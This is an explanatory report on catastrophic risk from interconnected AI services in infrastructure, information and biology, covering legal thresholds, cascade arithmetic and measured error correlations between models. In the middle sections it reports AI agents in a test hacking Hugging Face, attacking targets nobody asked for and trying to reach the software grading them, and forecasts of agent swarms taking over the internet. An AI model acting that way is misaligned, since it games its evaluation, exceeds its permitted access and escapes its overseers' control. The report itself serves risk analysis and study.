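# Catastrophic risks from interconnected AI services in infrastructure, public information and biology

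## AI services, how they are connected, and what counts as a catastrophe

An AI service is an AI system offered to users or other software for a particular kind of task, such as translating documents, answering a bank's customers or forecasting the next day's electricity demand. By 2026 few such services work independently. They use one another for parts of their work, many run on the same few underlying models, and some act directly on systems that whole societies depend on. This raises the question of what large-scale harm could follow when many of them act together in critical infrastructure, public information and biology, which is a different question from whether any one AI system is safe. Writers differ in what they mean by AI services, the links between them and "catastrophe", so these terms need defining first.

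### Services, models and agents

An AI model is a trained program that turns an input into an output. A service is what a company builds around the model, including the instructions, the data it can look up, the permissions and the price. The kind of model that matters most here is the "foundation model". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI, defines this as a model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). One such model can sit inside a tutoring app, an insurer's helpdesk and a programming tool at the same time. It is then a shared model, meaning one underlying AI model on which many separate services run. The customers of those three products may not know that they are using the same model.

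An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or machines. If someone asks an ordinary chat service for a cheaper supplier, it returns a list. An agent given the same request might compare the suppliers, fill in the forms, place the order and follow up on the delivery. An agent is also a service if somebody offers it as one, and it differs from an ordinary chat service only by degree. The difference matters because an agent may act on a mistake before anyone checks, whereas a wrong answer from a chat service has no effect until a person acts on it.

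### Drexler's picture of many services

The idea that advanced AI might consist of services goes back to the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) disputed a view then common among people worried about advanced AI, that it would be a single rational agent that repeatedly rewrites itself to become more capable until no one can control it.

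Drexler argues that if AI can gradually automate human tasks, it can gradually automate AI research, which is made up of human tasks. AI would then speed up its own improvement, but across a whole industry of tools and teams rather than through one machine rewriting itself. Such an industry could eventually build a service for any task people want done, including building new services. Drexler called the result "comprehensive AI services". Together, the services could do whatever a self-improving agent could, so nobody would have much reason to build that agent. Agents would still exist as one class of product among others.

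The safety case for AI services is that a system built to deliver a bounded result, with bounded resources and in a bounded time, has no use for money or influence. Drexler's favourite example is translation. Translating well may require a great deal of knowledge about psychology, history and engineering, but the system's task ends once it has turned one text into another. Larger jobs would go to combinations of specialised services, some of which would only coordinate the others. A self-driving car already works a little like this, with separate components for perception, planning and guidance.

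Critics doubted that AI services would stay separate. The economist Robin Hanson, who largely sided with Drexler, collected their objections in an essay, *How Lumpy AI Services?*. Rohin Shah, one of the critics he quotes, noted that in deep learning, systems trained as a whole on a task had tended to beat systems that engineers assembled from parts. Shah expected services to come first and a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks later. Another critic argued that if many services need similar faculties, it is cheaper to build those faculties once. Hanson replied that observers since Marx have predicted that efficiency would merge firms into a few giants, but firms have mostly stayed smaller than that because doing everything in-house often costs more. In Hanson's reading, both sides agreed that it is easier to observe and control what passes between services than what happens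 inside them.

The outer layer of AI as companies deploy it in 2026 looks much as Drexler described it. Companies sell AI as services, services contain other services, and agents are products with prices and terms of use. His account of learning has also held up rather well. Drexler argued that vehicles or other agents of the same kind would pool what they learn in one central process. With *N* agents reporting back, collecting a given amount of experience takes 1/*N* of the time one agent would need, the training cost per agent falls in the same proportion, and each new copy of the skill costs no more than a software download. Developers of today's large models train centrally and run many copies, and the same arithmetic partly explains why so many services share so few models. Drexler's report focuses on the benefits of this arrangement, but it copies flaws as easily as skills.

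Drexler thought it implausible that the best approach would be to train a single system both to converse wittily and to drive well, and he expected broad ability to come from well-focused components. Developers instead train one general model and adapt it to thousands of uses, which is close to what the critic of duplicated faculties had in mind. Drexler's translation system, with its encyclopedic knowledge, is not far from a modern language model, but he was wrong about how much else the same system would do. Separate products can therefore run on the same model, so two services that seem to check each other may not be independent.

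AI services' tasks have also become less limited. A translator stops when the text ends, but many agents in 2026 have open-ended assignments and keep working through accounts and tools. California's SB 53 requires developers to report certain cases in which a model uses deception to get around its developer's monitoring. In 2019 Drexler could write that "current technology presents no catastrophic risks". Six years later, SB 53's findings list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as things that advanced systems might make possible unless developers take care. The findings express concern and are not evidence that the danger is real, but they show how far the discussion has shifted.

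### Four ways in which services become connected

An electricity retailer might use AI in several parts of its business. When a customer asks about a bill, its AI assistant sends the question to a billing service and passes on the reply. One service calling another is the most visible kind of connection, and it can run through many layers, since the billing service may call a third service that the retailer has never heard of. Agents that interact this way can also fail as a group, through miscoordination, conflict or collusion.

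The retailer's assistant may run on the same model as a hospital's appointment desk, or in the same cloud provider's data centres. A fault in the model or an outage at the provider would then affect both, so the retailer and the hospital are connected even though they exchange no messages and have no contract with each other. Few customers could map these connections, because a firm that buys an AI service may not know which model it uses, and the supplier can replace the model without changing anything the customer sees.

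AI services can also be connected through what they publish. Suppose the retailer's forecasting service takes in news and weather reports, some of them written by another company's AI. An error in a report becomes an error in the forecast. If the retailer publishes its forecast, a third system may treat it as independent confirmation of the report. Nobody set up this connection, and no contract or technical interface records it.

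Finally, services can act on the same physical or social system. The retailer's software controls when home batteries charge, and a carmaker's software does the same for parked cars. Both start charging when the price of electricity drops, so the local network has to carry the two loads at once. Each service works correctly, but they are connected through the electricity network, and testing either one alone would not reveal that connection. Markets and public opinion can connect services in the same way, through prices or people's beliefs.

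Drexler's idea of safety through visible interfaces works best for calls between services, because the messages can be logged and permission can be refused. It helps much less with the other three kinds of connection, which may have no interface to monitor.

### Common-cause failure and cascade

Many parts of a system can fail at once in two ways. In a common-cause failure, the parts fail because they share a fault, and no part's failure causes another's. For example, a mill ships contaminated flour, and a dozen bakeries that have no dealings with one another all sell bad bread. In a cascade, a failure spreads because each failing part overloads or disables others. For example, an accident closes a main road, drivers divert to a side road until it jams, and the queue then blocks a junction that the accident had not directly affected.

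Shared faults worry engineers because they can make several services fail together far more often than independent faults would. Suppose a bank has three AI services check each payment, and each service misses one fraud in a hundred. If the misses are independent, all three miss the same fraud with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one time in a million. Now suppose that one miss in ten comes from a blind spot in a model that all three share. The probability that all three miss the same fraud rises to about 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand, which is a thousand times higher even though each service is as accurate as before. Adding a fourth service on the same model would hardly help. These figures are invented, and the proportion of misses that real AI services share has to be measured.

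The size of a cascade depends largely on *m*, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If *m* is constant and below 1, a chain that begins with one failure will have 1/(1 − *m*) failures on average, including the first. That is two failures if *m* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *m* is 1 or above, the chain may still end early by chance, but it may also continue until there is little left to fail. In real networks *m* changes as the load shifts, but the formula still shows how a system running close to its limits can go from small disturbances to very large ones with little warning.

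Common-cause failures and cascades also call for different remedies. Using different models, different suppliers and a person who works from other information protects against common-cause failure. Spare capacity protects against cascades, as do breaks in the network where a failure can stop. Shared models and shared clouds tend to lead to common-cause failures, while calls between services and shared physical systems tend more to lead to cascades. A shared fault can also disable enough parts at once to start a cascade among the rest.

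### How much harm makes a catastrophe

A catastrophe, in the sense that matters here, is harm on the scale of mass death or very large economic loss. That leaves a wide range, and American state law has settled near the bottom of it. Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, "catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things in it:

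- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state has already opened a portal where large developers must register. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same two figures and the same three kinds of conduct. The original act used the term "critical harm" and a different casualty figure, with the threshold set at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

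A federal proposal has since adopted the same threshold. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic has shared a draft with members of Congress under which the government could ask a judge to halt a model that poses a near-term risk of harm above $1 billion or harm to more than 50 people. The threshold would then matter far more than it does in the states, where it mainly determines what developers must assess, publish and report. Baker Botts added in November 2026 that none of the incidents recently disclosed by the leading laboratories had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths.

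Researchers often use "catastrophe" for much larger events. One scenario for an attack on the power grid involves $100 billion in damage, a hundred times the statutory figure, and writers on global catastrophic risk commonly reserve the term for deaths in the millions or losses in the trillions of dollars. A factory fire could meet the legal threshold for size but fall far below theirs. Two people who agree about everything that might happen can therefore still disagree about whether AI might cause a "catastrophe", and a probability of catastrophe means little without a stated threshold.

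The legal definitions also cover some harms from connected services better than others. They require a single incident in which a frontier model, meaning a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, does something on the list. If the battery and car-charging software from the earlier example blacked out a region, the loss might run to billions, but the event would probably fall outside both laws, because nobody attacked anything, no model escaped control, and neither service need contain a frontier model. Harms to public information fit the definitions even less well. The list includes extortion and theft by false pretence but not campaigns that mislead a population, and under the New York act a fall in the value of shares does not count as lost property. Both acts also exclude harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, unless the model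 materially contributed to it, which may be hard to establish when several services each add a little.

### Why infrastructure, information and biology

AI services can do serious damage in many fields, but in infrastructure, public information and biology the harm can spread well beyond where it starts. If an AI service misreads an X-ray, the patient suffers, but the error does not pass to the patient in the next bed. A power failure, by contrast, soon affects water pumps, telephone masts and hospitals that were working normally. A false report spreads as people and machines repeat it, and can change what people do in places its author never thought of. An infectious disease passes from person to person without further help from whoever released it. In each case, the size of the first failure does not reliably indicate the size of the final harm, so one or more services with modest roles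 could in principle set off much greater harm. The three fields are not equally well established as routes to catastrophe. SB 53's findings mention hacking and biological attacks, while the case for public information is more indirect and rests largely on how much everything else, including emergency response, depends on people knowing what is going on.

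## Three views of where a catastrophe would come from

Researchers disagree about where large-scale harm from AI services would start. In the interaction view, services can be dangerous in combination even if each is safe when tested alone. In the adversary view, a catastrophe needs a person who intends harm or a capable AI with a harmful aim, and connections between services only extend that adversary's reach. People who hold the resilience view expect slow adoption, institutions and ordinary repair work to keep both kinds of harm below catastrophe. Most writers mix these views to some degree, but their emphasis affects whether safety money goes first to the links between services, to the models and the people who might misuse them, or to recovery after something breaks.

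### The interaction view

Suppose a storm is coming, and two hospitals each have an AI agent that buys fuel for the backup generators. Each agent faithfully serves its own hospital, and they bid against each other until both hospitals pay three times the usual price for fuel they could have split at the start. A test of either agent alone would have found nothing wrong, as with the home batteries and parked cars that overload a local network.

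Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that this kind of problem is general. Developers test AI systems in isolation, but the systems will increasingly interact in use. Even if each agent pursues what its owner wants, owners whose interests diverge can still come into conflict. Errors that are tolerable in one system can also compound across many. If a task passes through ten services that are each right 99% of the time, and none catches another's mistakes, the final result is right about 90% of the time (0.99 to the power of 10). With fifty such services, it is right about 61% of the time. The 99% is hypothetical, but accuracy declines in this way along any such chain if the errors are independent. A group of agents may also have dangerous abilities or goals that nobody could find in any single member.

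Hammond and colleagues list seven conditions that make such failures more likely. Agents may have private information, be unable to make promises that others believe, adapt to one another in feedback loops, or pick up bad habits because competition rewards them. A small change in which agents are connected can alter the behaviour of a whole network. Groups can develop abilities or goals of their own, and links between agents give attackers new ways to attack. The interaction view therefore includes attackers, but much of the list would apply even if there were none.

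In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform. Most safety methods assume that AGI would arrive as a single system, which its developer could test before release. Tomašev and colleagues think general ability may first appear in a group of agents that each lack it, which they call a "patchwork AGI".

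Their example is a financial report. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to find market news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to run the analysis, then writes the report. None of the four could have done this alone. A group with enough agents of different skills, and some way for them to find one another, might eventually be able to do everything people routinely do. The group might also hire people for physical jobs or narrow expert work while the agents set the objectives, which Tomašev and colleagues count as a weaker form of the same thing.

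The economic part of the argument resembles Drexler's. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialised agents, and common communication standards let those agents combine. Software agents also have some advantages over human organisations. They exchange information very quickly, and if they are copies of one model they are less likely to work at cross purposes. (Copies also share the model's faults, so what makes a group easier to coordinate can make it more fragile.)

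A patchwork AGI could arrive without anyone noticing. It could build up gradually, or appear suddenly when someone introduces better software for dividing up tasks. Tests of individual models for dangerous abilities would not detect it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of AI systems that routinely solve problems, across a wide range of fields, that no member can solve alone.

It is much harder to accept that such failures would lead to a catastrophe, because neither paper shows how often they happen or how large they become. Hammond and colleagues describe groups of advanced agents as still rare and often tightly controlled, and want new tests partly to find out how likely and severe the risks are. Tomašev and colleagues write that their framework concerns a future network of agents, not the present one. Their four-agent team also divides its work much as a human office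 would, and anyone who deliberately assembles such a team can test it as a whole. Drexler's critics would add that one general agent may outperform the patchwork, in which case testing single systems would cover most of what matters. That objection is stronger now because individual models have improved a good deal since his paper appeared.

A general agent would not remove the problem, though, because its developer could run millions of copies, as Hammond and colleagues note. Those copies would work for customers with competing interests and would interact constantly. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The incident made groups of agents less hypothetical, but it is poor evidence about what unrelated services would do together, because all the agents belonged to one developer. The size of the harm is still uncertain, and Tomašev and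 colleagues themselves say it depends on adoption. If agents remain costly to deploy, the network will stay sparse and general ability will emerge later.

### The adversary view

The main reason for thinking that extreme harm requires an adversary is that attacks, unlike accidents, are deliberate. An attacker can choose the target and the moment at which a failure will hurt most, and can look for another way to cause harm after engineers repair a service.

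In 2023, Dan Hendrycks and co-authors described both kinds of adversary in a catalogue of AI risks that also covered competitive races and accidents inside organisations. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) credits them with listing ways people could misuse AI, but criticises their account of losing control to an AI as only "a high-level conjecture" about deception by a superintelligent system. The criticism is that showing a catastrophe is conceivable gives governments little to act on.

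Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has since been more specific about who the adversary might be. His *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, set out to map the dangers of powerful AI. He discussed the danger that AI might "go rogue and overpower humanity", as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), before turning to people who misuse it. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote of casualties "potentially in the millions or more" and listed authoritarian governments and AI companies themselves among the possible culprits. He included the companies because they control large data centres and the most advanced models, and some could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

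In September 2026 Amodei applied the argument to a real event in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. They did little economic damage, but Amodei thinks a group with "greater capabilities but a similar level of misalignment" could have caused a catastrophe. (Misalignment means that an AI pursues something other than what its developers intended.) Because AI progress is accelerating, he worries that within 6–12 months such a group could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under common control. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, hundreds of times the $1 billion threshold in American state laws, and expected it to grow if safeguards lag behind. The essay called for the industry to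 slow down, and Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* that Anthropic had committed itself to the first step of his plan. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO issues biggest AI warning yet* quotes the central passages.

This forecast overlaps with the interaction view because it concerns a group of agents. But the danger comes from the agents' abilities and aims, and the aims need not be hostile. The agents in July were trying to get at the software that graded their test. A narrow aim like that would be enough for Amodei's argument if a sufficiently capable system pursued it with no regard for anyone else.

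A catastrophe may also come from people who use AI agents to cause harm deliberately. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's vice-president of strategic futures, finds it more troubling that malicious actors will soon deploy large groups of agents on purpose, with advantages that OpenAI's agents lacked. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, describes research at Google and Anthropic on early cases in which state-backed and criminal hackers used groups of agents to automate their attacks. Anthropic also saw attackers switch to open-source models after its own model's safeguards hindered them, so one company's precautions may only push attackers to other models.

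Security specialists quickly criticised the botnet forecast. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that the internet runs on many different networks and technologies, and that taking over all of it would be nearly impossible and very expensive. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, pointed to running costs. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little once it has hijacked the machines, whereas agents need a model and continuous computing power. A company that sells access to a model can watch for abuse and cut the attacker off. An attacker who uses an open-source model avoids that check but still has to pay for the computing. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, considers it unrealistic that copies would keep reappearing around the world as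 people shut them down, because the best models need huge data centres to run.

Other critics doubt that the July incident reveals any harmful aim. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told Gulf News that the agents communicated because their training rewarded it, and that the security around them was extremely lax. Sabin notes that the agents were taking part in a hacking test, for which OpenAI had turned off its safety classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous behaviour. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, warns against treating agents' written reasoning as a record of intentions, since it may be a rationalisation generated after the fact from familiar themes in the training text. If so, the transcripts are not enough to support Amodei's description of the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective".

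Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from new technology, replies that an AI might obtain computing power from an outside provider, and its developer could then no longer switch it off. The shortage of suitable machines that Thickstun describes still limits how many such places there are. The argument about motives is a weaker objection to Amodei's view, because an attack does the same damage whether or not the attacker meant it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a generally sceptical essay about AI doom, accepts that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage".

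The specialists' objections are strong evidence against a takeover of the entire internet, but weaker evidence against a smaller attack that would still be catastrophic by the legal standard. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global impact. A weaker part of Amodei's forecast is its assumption that misalignment will stay at its present level while capability grows for a year. The passages also include nothing about containment improving during that year. An embarrassing failure gives companies and governments a reason to improve it, and the resilience view is mainly concerned with whether they do so in time.

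### The resilience view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this view its best-known form in April 2025, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, and they expect its effects to arrive as fast as organisations learn to use it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term allows for enormous change. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

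Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing an AI method, turning it into a product, and getting people to use the product. The first can advance very fast while the other two lag. They had surveyed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. Caution explains much of the delay. A sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

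AI adoption is slow even where mistakes do little harm. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Factories took nearly 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. If power companies and hospitals are similarly slow, few essential services will come to depend on the same new model at the same time, and many faults will show up while their effects are still local.

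Institutions can also respond after something goes wrong. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices plunged, and automated trading is thought to have played a part. Regulators then made a repeat less likely by introducing new circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically when prices move too far. The crash is also a good example of the interaction view, because trading programs contributed to the shock together.

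People have long predicted computer security disasters that did not happen. Mint's *Fears of AI-induced armageddon are overdone* notes that a group of hackers told the US Senate in 1998 that any one of them could make the internet unusable in 30 minutes, and that the American defence secretary warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbour" in 2012. Many hacks followed, but no catastrophe. Silicon Prairies draws a similar lesson from the Morris worm of 1988, a student's self-copying program that disabled some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of the internet. It was an accident, and it helped institutions prepare for deliberate attacks. This history deserves some weight, though nearly all of it predates AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

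Events in the summer of 2026 exposed a gap in the argument about adoption. Hospitals wait for evidence and approval, but criminals and AI laboratories testing new models do not. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before anyone had deployed them, although the Knight First Amendment Institute essay had argued that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not while companies develop it.

Kapoor and Narayanan conceded much of this in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a September 2026 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They said they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how unevenly AI improves, and so how quickly it could become good at hacking. They now consider cyberattacks an urgent risk, because agents can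 carry them out autonomously, and think it plausible that attackers will gain an advantage over defenders.

Kapoor and Narayanan have kept the rest of the framework. They think recent events support their prediction of continuity, in which warning signs appear well before disaster. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely. Known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Kapoor and Narayanan put more hope in AI control, which means restricting and monitoring an AI from outside, than in further work on alignment. Neither stops people from using AI maliciously, so they also want stronger defences against specific dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their optimism therefore depends on people doing this work. Even in 2025 they were describing what they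 considered the median outcome and gave no probabilities, which leaves room for much worse outcomes.

The hardest problem for the resilience view may be speed. Gulf News notes that a company like Google can strengthen its defences, but schools, hospitals and water treatment systems can take years to fix their software. Obsolete's *Will AI Break the Internet?* argues that AI models find and exploit flaws faster than anyone can repair them, and that rushed repairs make outages more likely. Obsolete wants a freeze on the development of frontier AI, and its presentation of the evidence reflects that. But if the argument is right, some of the disruption now comes from the repair work the resilience view relies on.

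### Where the views part

The dispute is over five questions about how the world works. None of these writers answers all five directly, so some of their positions can only be inferred from their arguments.

The three views differ first on whether AI services will fail together. Hammond and colleagues list failures among similar agents as one of the dangers of networks, and the interaction view predicts that shared models will make joint failures common, even without an attacker. On the adversary view, engineers will fix such accidents, and the serious losses will come when somebody deliberately exploits a shared weakness. The resilience view predicts few joint failures in essential services, because cautious operators adopt slowly and keep older systems running, and quick recovery from those that occur. The faulty update that a security firm sent out in 2024 fits none of the three views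 well. It grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world without any attacker, but the world recovered. A flaw in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of websites, fits the adversary view better. It became public in October 2026, and Zvi wrote in *AI #191* that news of it leaked a day before the repair was ready. Website operators then had to act quickly because others could use the flaw against them.

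The views also differ on when agents will coordinate without anyone asking them to. The interaction view predicts coordination in ordinary commercial use, between agents from different companies, some of it harmful even though every agent follows its instructions. The adversary view predicts dangerous coordination mainly among highly capable agents with a common aim, or among agents organised by an attacker. The resilience view predicts coordination where training rewards it and weak security allows it, so the problem should shrink as developers adopt proper controls. A case like Hugging Face at a company with good controls would count against this prediction.

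How far failures spread depends partly on *m*, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. On the interaction view, *m* can rise above 1 without warning because small changes in a network can have large effects. On the adversary view, most chains of failures die out unless somebody keeps starting new ones. On the resilience view, spare capacity, circuit breakers and the variety of real networks will usually hold *m* below 1. Some recent evidence suggests that large disruptions need no attacker. Obsolete describes a week in late 2026 in which core services failed at Microsoft, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, and all domestic departures in the United States stopped. In each case, officials or the companies reported no evidence of a cyberattack. Zvi, in *AI #195*, includes overload from AI and hurried repairs among the explanations for a run of similar incidents. Grounded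 flights are far less serious than mass death, and several separate failures in one week do not amount to a cascade.

Attackers have usually been limited by a lack of skilled people, time or money. The adversary view depends most on AI removing these bottlenecks, and its proponents expect small groups to soon run campaigns that once required a state. Obsolete reports that apparent amateurs used AI to hack more than 100 companies, in some cases for as little as $50 each. On the interaction view, a group of agents could assemble the missing skills even if no single service offered them all, so safeguards on each service might not be enough. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the bottleneck for most cybercriminals is turning a successful break-in into money. This implies many more small attacks before any increase in very large ones, which is consistent with the cheap hacks Obsolete describes.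 Their argument is less reassuring about attackers who want destruction rather than money.

There is least evidence on whether harms in different domains make one another worse. The interaction view predicts that they will, through connections nobody planned, and it partly overlaps with the view that a catastrophe will build up from many smaller crises. On the adversary view, combined harms will matter mainly if someone arranges them, for example by spreading false information during an attack on the power supply. The resilience view implies that specific defences in each domain will contain most of the harm, though this becomes harder if the same emergency services, communications and public trust have to support all of them at once.

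## Whether AI services built on the same models fail together

The interaction view predicts that services that share a model will often fail together, and the resilience view doubts this. Which view is right depends largely on how similar the services' errors are. In a large group, even a slight similarity has a big effect.

### Why shared errors do not cancel

Suppose a thousand companies each run a fleet of home batteries and use an AI service to forecast how much power the fleet will draw in the next hour. A typical forecast is about 10 megawatts (MW) too high or too low. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel in the total. But if every forecast comes from the same model, and that model underestimates demand on the first cold evening of autumn, the forecasts that evening will all be too low and their errors will add up.

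Statisticians describe this with the correlation between two fleets' errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Let σ be the typical size of one fleet's error (its standard deviation) and *N* the number of fleets. The variance of the total error is *N*σ² for the fleets taken singly, plus ρσ² for each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ways of pairing one fleet with another. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average error:

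σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*)

Adding more fleets shrinks the second term towards zero but does nothing to the first, so the variance never falls below ρσ².

If the thousand fleets' errors are independent, their total is off by about 316 MW (10 × √1,000), but a correlation of only 0.1 raises that to about 3,180 MW, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. At that correlation, a thousand fleets average out their errors no better than ten independent fleets, because the effective number of fleets, for *N* fleets with correlation ρ, is *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), which cannot exceed 1/ρ. Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice by comparing two fleets, puts the total off by about 1,050 MW.

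The formula uses one average correlation for all conditions, but real services might err independently for years and then all go wrong on the same unusual day. It also leaves out constant bias, as when a model always forecasts slightly too low.

Researchers call heavy reliance on one model or method "algorithmic monoculture". *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can seem best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than if they had made noisier, independent judgments. In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues found that systems with shared components tend to reject the same people.

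### How alike different companies' models are

The battery companies could buy their forecasts from different AI developers, but this would protect them only if the developers' models make different mistakes. Several recent measurements suggest that the models often make the same ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, two models that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on about 5% of questions, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. By the formula for the effective number, the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

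Across all the leading models in the experiment, pairs from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as pairs of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Hard questions that all the models get wrong could produce this pattern, so Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, measured using smaller open models. The adjustment hardly changed the correlation on the main test. The 0.56 figure rests on 400 questions, on which each model made only about 30 errors, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.68.

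Models also share errors on other kinds of task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had error correlations averaging 0.77. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1–0.3, but that figure comes from an earlier study, so the comparison is only rough. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities and found a correlation of about 0.91 between repeated answers from one small model and 0.59 between answers from different models. At 0.59, combining answers from thirty different models reduces error less than combining answers from two independent models would.

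Other results are evidence against shared failures. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models scored the same texts, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.52, ranging from 0.85 for sentiment to 0.23 for specificity. Models that disagree this much about specificity cannot share most of their errors on it. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as they might if they lacked the same knowledge. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mostly from one small model.

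Ali's finding is a reason for caution about multiple-choice tests, where models can agree on a wrong answer for uninteresting reasons. To account for this, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares the wrong answers two models share with how strongly those options attract other models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) made a similar adjustment on 46 science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of them and chose the same wrong answer on 10, about twice as often as expected by chance. The sample is tiny, but the models were also confident in their shared errors.

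Leading models from different companies share many errors, though how many depends heavily on the task. Nearly all of this evidence comes from language tasks and quizzes, so 0.56 is not a suitable value for the battery formula. Specialised demand forecasters might share far fewer errors, or far more if they all use the same weather forecast.

Mixing different kinds of model seems to help more than mixing models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open ones. Adding five open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a group of just GPT, Claude and Grok, so a company that cares only about its own average result has little reason to pay for the extra independence. *The Self Driving Portfolio*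 (2026), which describes 21 investment agents that review one another's work, warns that a common language model could turn them all into "a single hidden bet". Its proposed remedies include conventional calculation methods whose results do not depend on any language model.

### Simulated markets

Similar errors matter more when services act on the same thing, as traders do on a price. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value, then compared what remained. Across the 21 pairs of models, the remainders were more alike when the two models were more capable. Whether the two came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging any number of these models could not reduce the variance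 below 0.010, nearly half the 0.021 of a single model. That limit is the floor ρσ², with a correlation ρ close to 0.5.

The link with capability is plausible but less certain than it looks. The 21 pairs are not independent evidence because they come from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model affects all six.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in a single stock whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each simulation mixed traders run by one AI model with traders who bought and sold at random, and the proportion of AI traders ranged from none to all. The researchers kept the total number of traders fixed and say the effect of changing it has yet to be tested. When the information was accurate, the AI traders agreed with one another and were right, and more AI trading kept the price closer to the true value.

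In another version, every AI trader received eight comments each round claiming that its estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were AIs, the pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance and less often than the other two models.

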